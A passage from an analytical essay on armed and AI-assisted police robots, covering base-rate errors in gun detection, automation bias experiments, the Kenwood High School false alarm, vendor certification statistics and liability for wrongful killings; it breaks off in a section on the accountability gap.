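Suppose that police robots view 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are lethal threats. Even software that catches 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1,000 people who pose no lethal threat, along with about 10 who do. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags would be lethal threats.

The software is right about 99.9 per cent of the people it sees, but a robot would use force only on the people it flags, and 99 out of 100 of those are innocent. Statisticians call the share of real cases in a population the *base rate*, and when it is this low, even a small error rate produces many more false flags than true ones. For 99 per cent of the flags to be right, the software could make only one false flag for every 99 true ones. With 10 threats per million people, that is about 0.1 false flags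 per million, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million.

Midches' *IVA Pro in Action*, a blog post by a company that sells security equipment, gives figures from a trial of gun-detecting cameras at a school. People walked past the cameras about 92,000 times, and the cameras flagged about 270 possible guns. A second check, which took up to about 10 seconds, confirmed six. Five were weapons that people had brought to test the system, and the sixth, the only confirmed alert that wasn't from a test, was a false alarm.

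These figures come from the seller and can't be used to work out how many weapons the cameras missed. If they are right, the second check cut the false-positive rate from about 0.3 per cent to about 1 in 92,000. That is an impressive improvement, but the rate is still about 100 times too high for the example above. Ten seconds is also a long time to wait if someone is shooting.

Even a company that monitors a huge number of cameras rarely detects a gun. ZeroEyes analyses over three billion images a day, according to Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection*, but ZeroEyes (2026) reported just over 1,000 confirmed guns since 2023, or about one a day. If its software wrongly flagged only one image in a million, it would produce 3,000 false flags a day. This may be why the company has people review every detection.

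A flag is much more likely to be right when police already know that there is an attacker. Suppose he is in a building with 50 other people and the software has the same error rates. It has a 99 per cent chance of flagging him, and it wrongly flags an average of 0.05 people. About 95 per cent of flags are then right, and the other 5 per cent fall on innocent people.

| People in view | False-positive rate | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
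|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, including 10 threats | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000, including 10 threats | 1 in 10 million | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| One attacker and 50 others | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |
| One attacker and 50 others | 2% | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

The case for letting robots decide is strongest in the building. The call that brought the police has already ruled out most of the millions of harmless situations, and a machine's speed matters most there. Frightened officers might also do worse than one innocent person in 21. Rejecting autonomous robots because of the figures for a million people does not address this argument.

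Its weakness is that it applies an error rate from ordinary conditions to a shooting. People in the building are running, hiding and holding phones, and some may be guards or plain-clothes officers holding guns. If these conditions raised the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 2 per cent, only half of the flags would be right, as the last row shows. The software may also assess each person many times as they move through the building, and each assessment could be wrong. If the emergency call was a hoax, everyone the software flags is innocent.

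Police could raise the threshold so that the software flags only the clearest cases. That would spare some innocent people, but the software would miss more attackers. How many innocent people to wrongly flag in order to catch more attackers is a moral question. Grother notes that the owner of a face recognition system sets its threshold to carry out a policy.

### The missing test

No public test appears to measure how well a machine judges lethal threats. A system could do well on all the tests cited here and still shoot a man who was putting his gun down. Tests of gun detectors measure how well they find weapons. NIST's video test covers identifying faces and explicitly excludes detecting anomalies and uncooperative behaviour. FairLens rewards models for declining to judge a face, and the British study checks descriptions of past events.

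AI models have meanwhile improved very quickly on general benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, programming and answering questions about pictures. This is good evidence that they are getting better at the individual skills needed to identify a threat. A model that reasons better about a scene may be less likely to mistake a book for a gun, so the weaknesses of the models in these studies may not be permanent.

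But better general performance does not guarantee better judgement of people. In FairLens, Qwen2.5-VL answered 82.8 per cent of the law-enforcement questions correctly, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, answered only 45.7 per cent correctly. Khazaie and colleagues argue that generic scores for visual question answering would not reveal such failures. General benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with a known answer, and they report a model's average accuracy. In a police encounter, there may be too little evidence to reach any answer, and a rare error can kill someone.

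A proper test would show the machine and calm human operators the same videos of realistic encounters that include people who surrender, lawful gun owners and plainclothes officers. Testers would need to film actors following a script, so that they knew what each person was going to do. Recordings of real shootings would not be enough, because nobody can know what a person would have done if the police had not shot him.

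The test would also have to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine wrongly flags fewer than one person in 10 million, testers would have to show it about 30 million harmless people without a false flag, which nobody could do. For a rate of one in 1,000, as in the building example, about 3,000 people would be enough. A manufacturer could stage a test of that size, so supporters of autonomous police robots could most easily test their strongest case.

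## How a model's score can become the decision to use force

A police department that knows its software makes mistakes will usually promise that a human checks every result. This check leaves the decision to use lethal force with a person only if that person could realistically reach a different conclusion. If operators approve nearly everything the software flags and have little other information, then in practice the software chooses whom they shoot, even without any change in the law.

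*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It is only part of the explanation, because a screen's layout and a department's rules can lead even a careful operator to follow the recommendation.

### One alert, from score to shot

Suppose a city flies an armed drone over a market square and requires a human operator to approve every shot. A workman comes out of a side door holding a cordless drill.

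The drone's software scores each object from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a handgun, and the workman's drill scores 0.71. Months earlier, the drone missed a real pistol in a test, so the police chief asked the manufacturer to make it more sensitive. The manufacturer lowered the threshold for an alert from 0.80 to 0.60. At the old threshold, the software would not have alerted the operator to the workman. The chief had in effect decided that more people carrying drills would come under suspicion so that fewer gunmen escaped notice. This was a policy decision, but it looked like a technical adjustment, and the city council never discussed it.

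The software then draws a red box labeled "ARMED PERSON" around the man. A score of 0.71 can be taken to mean that 71 out of 100 such objects are guns only if somebody has checked the scores against real results in places like this one. Where guns are rare, nearly all objects with that score may be harmless. The operator cannot tell how doubtful the match is, because an object that scores 0.99 gets the same label.

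The camera also zooms in on the man's hand, which cuts out his van and ladders. An operator who had seen the whole scene first might have thought "workman". Instead, the operator sees a dark shape that could be a gun and wonders whether it is one.

He has fifteen seconds to decide. He can approve the alert with one button, but to reject it he has to type an explanation, which his supervisor will read in the morning. Nobody reviews approvals unless someone complains. He also knows that if he rejects the alert and the man starts shooting, the log will show that he overruled a warning. If he approves it wrongly, he can at least say that the software made the same mistake.

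The operator presses the button and the drone fires. A human has formally made the decision to use force, but nothing required him to judge whether the man was about to hurt anyone, which is the central question in the law on deadly force.

One way to tell who decided is to ask whether the operator would have fired if he had seen the same scene without the model's box and label. If he would have held fire, the label made the difference. The operator still makes the decision if an alert only prompts him to look at the man and he then recognises the drill himself.

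### How people respond to a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement of a threat. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them beforehand that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

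| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement gave them no information. Their choices did not depend on whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a machine that gave its answer only in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

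These results do not show how often police would defer to a machine. The participants were not trained officers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real targeting. Participants also could not check their answer, because the symbol had disappeared. Someone who remembers the symbol poorly and believes the robot is better at the task is not foolish to follow it. Participants in the second experiment did, on average, believe the robot was better, but they had no good evidence for it.

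People who could check the advice were much harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where they could compare the aircraft with a guide, they had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice. The estimate was 18.2 per cent for 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier. West Point's training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

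The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so part of the problem may be deference to any second opinion. They were influenced more by what they were told about the adviser's testing, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers when told it had been extensive and 4.6 per cent when told it was still under way. The experimenters assigned these descriptions at random, so the descriptions gave no clue to whether the advice was right. A message on an operator's screen saying the system was well tested might have the same effect.

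The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, as it did for the operator who had to type an explanation. Better software does not necessarily help, because an operator who has seen 500 correct alerts in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

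### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn surrounded four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, the gun-detection product that EUSD had tested three years before. Omnilert had flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was waiting for a lift home after football practice and had been eating Doritos.

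Omnilert's staff checked the alert, thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 pm, and by 7.06 two school safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal still reported it at 7.17 to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived six minutes later, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

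Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal called. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert on her phone and enlarged the picture, which could have made her miss the cancellation message. She said she noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds. The four students sued in November 2026 and claim instead that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on this.

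Three reviewers corrected the machine within about two minutes, so people did not simply obey it. But the original alert was still on other people's phones, and one of them could restart the police response by messaging a colleague. The claim also became more definite as people passed it on. The school system insists that its alerts concern objects and not individuals, but the officers were looking for a person with a weapon. Neither the doubt about the object nor news of the cancellation seems to have reached them before they drew their guns.

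The responding officers may have been able to check the image themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint says that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police. The students' lawyers say that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it first. WMAR-2 News reported at the time that, after handcuffing and searching Allen, several officers studied it together and decided that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The officers were armed and had believed there was a gun. One of them thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

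Omnilert's defence shows how an alert threshold reflects a policy choice. The company told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is reasonable if a false alert only takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County since 2023 required a call to the police. But when a false alert gets past review, other people can be harmed, as happened at Kenwood, where four boys were held at gunpoint.

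### Face matches that were "only a lead"

Police have more experience with face recognition. Departments commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead and never as grounds for an arrest, but false matches have still led to wrongful arrests.

Robert Williams was one of the people wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and a search using a poor image from the shop's camera returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. The search report was marked in capital letters as an investigative lead only, not probable cause for an arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed them to a security contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

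The software had searched for somebody who looked like the thief, so a person comparing the six line-up photographs with the same video was likely to choose the same man, whether or not he was guilty. The line-up allowed the police to say that they had not relied on the software alone, but a human check adds little if it repeats the software's comparison. The detective could have looked for information the software had not used, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft.

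### Lavender

The most serious reported example comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that he was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

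The Israeli army denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check each target.

Kahn and colleagues also think the account of decisions within seconds was probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. Outsiders cannot settle which version is right. But if commanders accepted a certain level of confidence for a whole class of targets, the important human decision was setting that threshold. Suppose a commander accepts 90 per cent, the figure is accurate, and the army attacks 1,000 people. He has accepted that about 100 of them will be the wrong targets, without considering any of them individually.

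This would be unlawful for police even if every analyst followed the rules, because officers must justify deadly force against each person they use it on.

### The case for listening to the machine

Supporters of these systems can reply that a score is evidence like any other, and that a good officer wants more evidence. A program may detect a rifle barrel under a coat when a tired operator would miss it. If the operator ignores the alert because he has learned to distrust machines, people may die.

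The combat system of the warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the result and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. A rule telling operators to disregard software would not have prevented those deaths.

There is also good evidence that people can correct machines. The reviewers at Kenwood did so, and the cadets rarely followed wrong advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. That is less reassuring for police, because a gun alert looks like a fact rather than moral advice, and an officer who would reject a computer's judgment on whether killing is right may still believe its alert that a man is armed.

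Kahn and colleagues report that both their groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. This figure is doubtful because it covers about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include trials where people already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change.

The Chula Vista call about a man with a lighter is a better model for how technology can help, because the machine supplied a picture and a person judged it. If software had labeled that picture "gun", the operator would have had two apparently separate reports of a gun and might have looked less carefully.

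Supporters are right that police should not throw away useful information, and officers can use an alert to decide where to look. The problem starts when they also treat the alert as proof of what they will find there. An operator who gets used to a governor that can only block shots may also take the absence of a block as permission to fire, and stop checking for a child behind the suspect.

### What would keep the decision human

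An operator first needs evidence that does not come from the model. He should see the whole scene without boxes or labels, and before firing he should have to name something he has observed himself that makes the person an imminent threat. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a machine's advice, or providing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment about planning healthy meals. Asking for a quick first answer would not be enough. Participants in both of Holbrook's experiments gave one before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. However, they could not look again at what they had judged, and an operator could replay the video.

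The operator also needs time to decide, and the weapon should not fire if time runs out before he acts or if the radio link fails. A robot that fires unless someone stops it makes the decision itself whenever its operator hesitates. But a real attacker may kill someone in the few seconds the operator takes to decide.

One named person should make the decision, with the authority to refuse and access to everything known about the alert. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people get such messages. Cancelling an alert should also disable every copy of it, so that nobody acts on an old one.

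Refusing a strike should be no harder for an operator than approving one. In the market square, the department could have reversed its rule and required a written reason for firing instead of for holding fire. It could also test its operators by adding false alerts to training exercises, much as airports show security staff fake weapons on their X-ray screens. If operators approve most of the false alerts, their approval does little to catch the model's mistakes.

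Finally, the weapon could stay locked until a supervisor also approves. The supervisor's opinion is independent only if they watch the unlabelled video and reach a conclusion before hearing the operator's. A supervisor who sees only "ARMED PERSON, confirmed by operator" is likely to approve even if the label is wrong. Police could meet all of these conditions and still shoot the wrong person, but a human would have made that mistake.

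### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to putting such conditions into law. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. It also names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of it. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the EU or a member state can exempt the police by law from this last rule if it considers the rule disproportionate.

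These duties do not apply yet. When they do, they may not cover every relevant system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include a program that only detects guns. Article 14 also concerns what an overseer is able to do, and a department could give its operators a working override button but put them under so much pressure that they never press it.

The United States has no general rule of this kind, but some states restrict what police may do with a face match. Washington State does not let police use one as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland has a similar rule and requires additional, independently obtained evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. The line-up condition addresses the mistake that led to his arrest. None of these rules applies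 to software that detects guns, so Maryland's law did not protect Allen.

The Fourth Amendment might limit when police can act on an AI alert. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because the officers had no reason to think the caller was reliable, and it refused to make an exception for reports of guns. An AI alert resembles that call in some ways, since police may know little about how it was produced. But it usually comes with a picture, and police can find out how accurate past alerts were. In Baltimore County, so few alerts had turned out to need the police that this record would help the students more than the officers. The students' lawsuit claims an unreasonable search and seizure, so a court may have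 to decide how much weight to give an alert when nobody has checked it, or when somebody has checked it and found nothing.

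## What vendor certification can show, and who answers for a wrongful killing

A court deciding how far police may trust an alert will want to know how well the system was tested. The police may answer with a certificate, in which the maker, or a tester acting for it, states that the product meets a given standard. Although a certificate can be good evidence about a machine, it is poor evidence about a particular shooting. After a wrongful killing, the officer, the department and the maker may each cite the certificate as proof that they were careful.

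### What a certificate covers

Suppose a manufacturer sells a police drone that can fire by itself. According to its certificate, version 4.2 of the software shot nobody wrongly in 30,000 staged encounters, in daylight, at distances of 10 to 40 metres. A police chief who trusts the tester has useful evidence about that version under those conditions, but none about version 4.3 or about how the drone behaves at dusk, in rain or when a man is 60 metres away.

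Even within those limits, the certificate only gives an error rate across many encounters. If the drone meets a workman carrying a cordless drill, the police need a reason to shoot him in particular, and a low error rate doesn't give them one. Police already accept this about their own officers. Officers have to pass a shooting test before they carry a gun, but nobody would cite their scores to justify killing someone.

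The tests would also leave out some of the hardest questions. Testers can mark a staged shot as wrong only if they know the right answer, so they will write scripts where it is clear, such as one in which the actor drops his knife or turns out to be holding a phone. But whether force was necessary often depends on questions testers cannot answer, such as whether another hour of talking would have ended a siege.

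### Thirty thousand encounters without a mistake

Suppose the standard is fewer than one wrongful shot in 10,000 encounters. A robot that only just fails it, with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has a 0.9999 chance of getting through one encounter without a wrongful shot. If the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them is 0.9999 to the power *n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence must make *n* large enough that such a robot would pass by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

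0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answer. If the robot makes one mistake during the test, the testers need more encounters to reach the same confidence.

| Rate the testers want to rule out | Encounters needed with no wrongful shot | Encounters needed with one | Time for the error-free test, at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
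| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 days |

Nobody knows how often officers wrongly kill someone in an armed encounter, and the rate of one in 500 used earlier was invented for the example. If that rate were accurate, supporters of autonomous robots could argue that the last row is too strict, because a robot would only have to beat one in 500, and testers could check that in about two weeks.

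The encounters also have to be independent, which is difficult to arrange. Thirty thousand scenes with the same 50 actors in the same warehouse would repeat many of the same conditions, so they would provide much less evidence than 30,000 different scenes. A robot that never fired would also pass, so testers would need to measure separately how often it stops real attackers.

A maker who can choose which results to publish can also pass by repeating the test in secret and reporting only a successful run. A robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 full runs. This is a strong reason to have someone else run the test and publish every attempt.

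Software updates are probably the biggest problem. If the maker changes the software every month, testers who stage 100 encounters a day can test each version in only about 3,000, enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. Retesting only the part that changed would be risky, because improving a learned model's night vision may also change how it judges people in daylight. One of the models in FairLens did much worse on the law-enforcement questions than the version before it. Testers could run each new version on old recordings overnight, but people in a recording cannot react to the robot, and a maker who knew the recordings could tune the software to them.

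Reliability can improve slowly even in a simpler task, such as landing a drone. Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, sells docks that its drones take off from and return to. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told a conference that about one flight in 100 originally ended with the drone unable to land in its dock. The company has cut this to about one in 1,000 and wants to reach one in 10,000, but Bry said each tenfold improvement is harder than the last. Skydio can recognise a failed landing immediately and count failures during ordinary flights, whereas a police force cannot responsibly put a robot on patrol to find out how often it kills the wrong people.

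### How a certificate gains authority

A certificate can influence who gets shot even if no law gives it legal force. Suppose a state offers cities money for drones, but only for certified models. A city copies the condition into its purchasing rules. Its instructors then tell operators that the drone is "certified to 1 in 10,000", and under the training manual, operators should follow the drone's alerts unless they have a clear reason not to. An operator who rejects an alert now has to explain why he trusted his own judgment over a certified system.

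After a wrongful shooting, the city's lawyers could argue that a reasonable officer would also have trusted the drone. A judge might agree, since the test under *Graham* is what a reasonable officer would have done, and other cities could then cite the ruling in their own manuals. All of this could happen without anyone voting to let the drone decide. The West Point experiment suggests that the instructors' remark alone could make operators more willing to follow the drone.

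Figures from vendors and their customers can gain authority in a similar way. In June 2019 police in Huntington Park, California, put a Knightscope K5 patrol robot in the city's largest park. They did not have to invite competing bids, because Knightscope was the "sole source" of the K5, according to MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* The police compared June to December 2019 with the same months of 2018, and Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces their analysis.

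| | 2018, without the robot | 2019, with the robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of police activity | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

Three extra arrests could easily be due to chance. The fall in crime reports is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the robot is only one possible cause, and the police did not compare the park with a similar one that had no robot. Officers also issued 82 fewer citations, so they may have recorded fewer crimes because they visited the park less. The police labeled the first row "calls for service", although it includes activity that officers started themselves.

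Isaacs and colleagues add that Huntington Park's police chief admitted there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot. Knightscope still cited the city on a web page that describes technologies like its own as "known to be effective in reducing crime". WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* presents one park's figures as figures for the whole city, though that may have been the magazine's mistake.

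Later customers have often been disappointed. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that journalists found at least 21 security robot programmes since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, stopped its Knightscope pilot in May 2026 after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no arrests or tickets. A robot might still deter crime without catching anyone, so this does not prove that it was useless, but it does not show anything close to a 46 per cent reduction.

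### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv's scanners use AI to detect weapons on people walking through them. On 26 November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company for deceptive advertising. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the first count concerned "false and unsubstantiated claims" about how well the scanners work.

The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. More than 800 schools used the scanners. In October 2022 a student at one of them was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then made the system more sensitive, and its false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. Like the police chief who lowered the threshold in the market square, they could catch more weapons only by stopping more harmless people.

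The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or any test results, and would let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's interim chief executive said the settlement did not challenge the technology's fundamental effectiveness, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. The allegations did not go to trial.

In a New York subway trial, however, the scanners produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns, according to EFF. If each knife set off one alarm, about nine alarms in ten were false. An armed robot that relied on such a scanner could shoot someone over a false alarm that would lead only to a bag search at a subway entrance.

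A week after the Evolv action, the FTC announced a similar one against IntelliVision, which had allegedly claimed without adequate evidence that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* reports that the company agreed to a consent order. Such actions discourage false advertising, but they come after customers have bought the product and, in Evolv's case, two years after the stabbing.

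### Promises from manufacturers

In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products and to review what customers planned to do with them. Boston Dynamics had already forbidden customers to use its robot dog "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", as Human Rights Watch noted in 2021. These promises can prevent police from getting armed robots even where no law does. But they do not bind other manufacturers, such as Ghost Robotics, which has shown a robot carrying a firearm.

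A company can also change its mind. In 2020 Skydio published the principle "We will not put weapons on our drones" and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. On a podcast in June 2026, Bry said that he had "gotten some things wrong" on the subject and that it was not Skydio's place to tell the military what it may do. He confirmed that the US Army had experimented with dropping grenades from Skydio drones. A human operator released the grenades, and Bry did not directly retract Skydio's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) notes that the 2020 principle was still on the company's website.

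Bry argued that bans by companies put off responsible buyers, while hostile forces ignore the bans. He also thinks that people in uniform, who answer to elected leaders, are better placed than engineers to decide how to use the technology. The interviewer had asked about the military, and Bry did not announce a policy for police, so EFF goes too far in concluding from his remarks that Skydio will not restrict its customers at all. But Bry's argument is a good reason not to rely on companies. If elected leaders should decide, they have to pass a law, since otherwise a police department can decide for itself.

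Fewer companies may soon control what American police can buy. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, November 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal that covers police in the United States and Canada. Axon makes the Taser and has paused, but not ruled out, a drone that carries one. If Skydio and Axon both refused to arm drones, or decided to start, their decision would affect many police departments at once.

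### The case for independent tests and licences

Certification still has a role. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a government agency may ultimately have to test police robots thoroughly and license them before vendors can sell them. They also want minimum safety standards, rules on what vendors may claim, and a right to sue vendors for false claims. They would require companies to vet police customers and to be able to disable robots that a department misuses.

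Vendor certification would help small departments most, because they rarely have the staff or money to test a robot themselves. Even a short trial can reveal problems. 404 Media reports that San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for one month in 2024 and found that it struggled to scan badges and navigate. The airport then decided against a $21,000 one-year lease.

A licence would be most informative about functions that either work or don't. Testers can cut the radio link to see whether the weapon locks, and check that the main computer cannot operate the firing circuit and that every command is logged. These tests would make a remote-controlled weapon safer without requiring anyone to certify a machine's judgement of people.

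One danger of licensing is that a government licence for a robot that fires by itself would look like permission to let it fire. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by stating that a licence does not authorise anyone to use force and is no defence to a claim of wrongful killing. The lack of a licence could still count against a department, because sending out an untested armed robot is reckless.

### Whom the family can sue

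Suppose the shot in the market square kills the workman. The police chief who wanted a lower threshold, the manufacturer who set it and the operator who approved the alert all contributed to his death.

The operator is the most obvious person to sue, but *qualified immunity* may protect him. This American doctrine shields officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" when they acted. In practice, Isaacs and colleagues explain, the family needs an earlier ruling on nearly identical facts. In one case, officers released a police dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had forbidden this against a suspect who was lying down, but the court did not consider that close enough.

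Robots would keep creating situations that no court had ruled on, so the operator's lawyer could argue that no earlier case involved a drone, a misleading label and a fifteen-second limit. Even if the family won, the city would probably pay the damages instead of the operator, as cities usually do for their officers.

A supervisor who approved the shot could claim the same immunity. If she only oversaw the operator, a federal civil rights claim against her would have to be based on her own misconduct.

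The city cannot claim qualified immunity, but under federal civil rights law it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A robot may make that easier for the family to prove. The city can blame panic when a frightened officer shoots somebody, but when its drone follows a threshold that the police chief chose for every encounter, the city will find it harder to deny that this was its policy. However, the Supreme Court held in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) that police seize someone under the Fourth Amendment only by means they intentionally apply. If the drone had fired because of a malfunction, the family might have no Fourth Amendment claim and have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

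The family could still sue the manufacturer. Qualified immunity is meant for officials, so Isaacs and colleagues expect more lawsuits against vendors, perhaps enough to make some products unprofitable for a time. Under product liability law, the family could argue that the drone was defective because a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the death. For example, the drone could have shown the operator the whole scene, or locked the weapon until a second person had looked. The manufacturer would reply that the police asked for the lower threshold and that a human approved the shot. Lawmakers could also shield vendors from lawsuits, as Congress did for gun makers in 2005 when it barred most suits over crimes committed with their products.

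Isaacs and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what went wrong. If police use a robot maliciously and it works as designed, they should be liable. If it malfunctions during a proper task, the manufacturer usually should be, unless the police took an obvious risk, such as sending a patrol robot of nearly 400 pounds into a crowded subway station. If a robot completes a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way, perhaps both should be liable. The workman's death does not clearly fit any of these cases, because the police made the software's error more likely and then failed to catch it.

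### Judging the robot against other robots

Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley proposed a "robotic reasonableness test" for self-driving cars. A court would compare the product's safety with that of similar products, and a company whose cars crashed more often than comparable ones would have to pay. The court would not have to find a careless person behind a decision that no person made.

A liability test that compares an armed robot with its competitors would work badly. If every manufacturer trained its software on similar pictures, all their drones might mistake drills for guns, and none would look worse than the rest. The family of a man killed by a better-than-average drone could also lose their case, although he was just as innocent as someone killed by a worse one. A court that ruled against them for this reason would be making the same mistake as a police chief who treats a low error rate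 as a reason to shoot.

Isaacs and colleagues give two further reasons why police robots differ from self-driving cars. People often use the robots to harm someone deliberately, whereas car crashes are usually accidents. The case for self-driving cars also assumes that they are safer than human drivers, but there is no evidence that robots judge people's intentions better than officers do. They therefore suggest that operators should perhaps face *more* liability as robots become more autonomous, to discourage police from handing difficult judgements to the robots.

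It would be unfair to put the extra liability on a junior operator who had fifteen seconds to decide and was shown a misleading label. The city chose the robot, the threshold and the time limit, so it makes more sense for the city to bear that liability.

Another proposal from the work on self-driving cars would help families more. Courts can infer carelessness from an accident itself if that kind of accident normally happens only when someone is careless. If courts applied this rule to robots, once the family showed that the drone had harmed a man who did nothing careless, the manufacturer would have to produce evidence that its software was not at fault. This is fairer than expecting the family to find the error, because the manufacturer has the code and can best interpret the logs.

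### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons create an *accountability gap*, in which nobody is to blame for a wrongful killing. If the drone had chosen the workman and fired by itself, no operator would have decided to kill him, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The programmers did not know he existed. The police chief had tested the drone and had no reason to expect this mistake.

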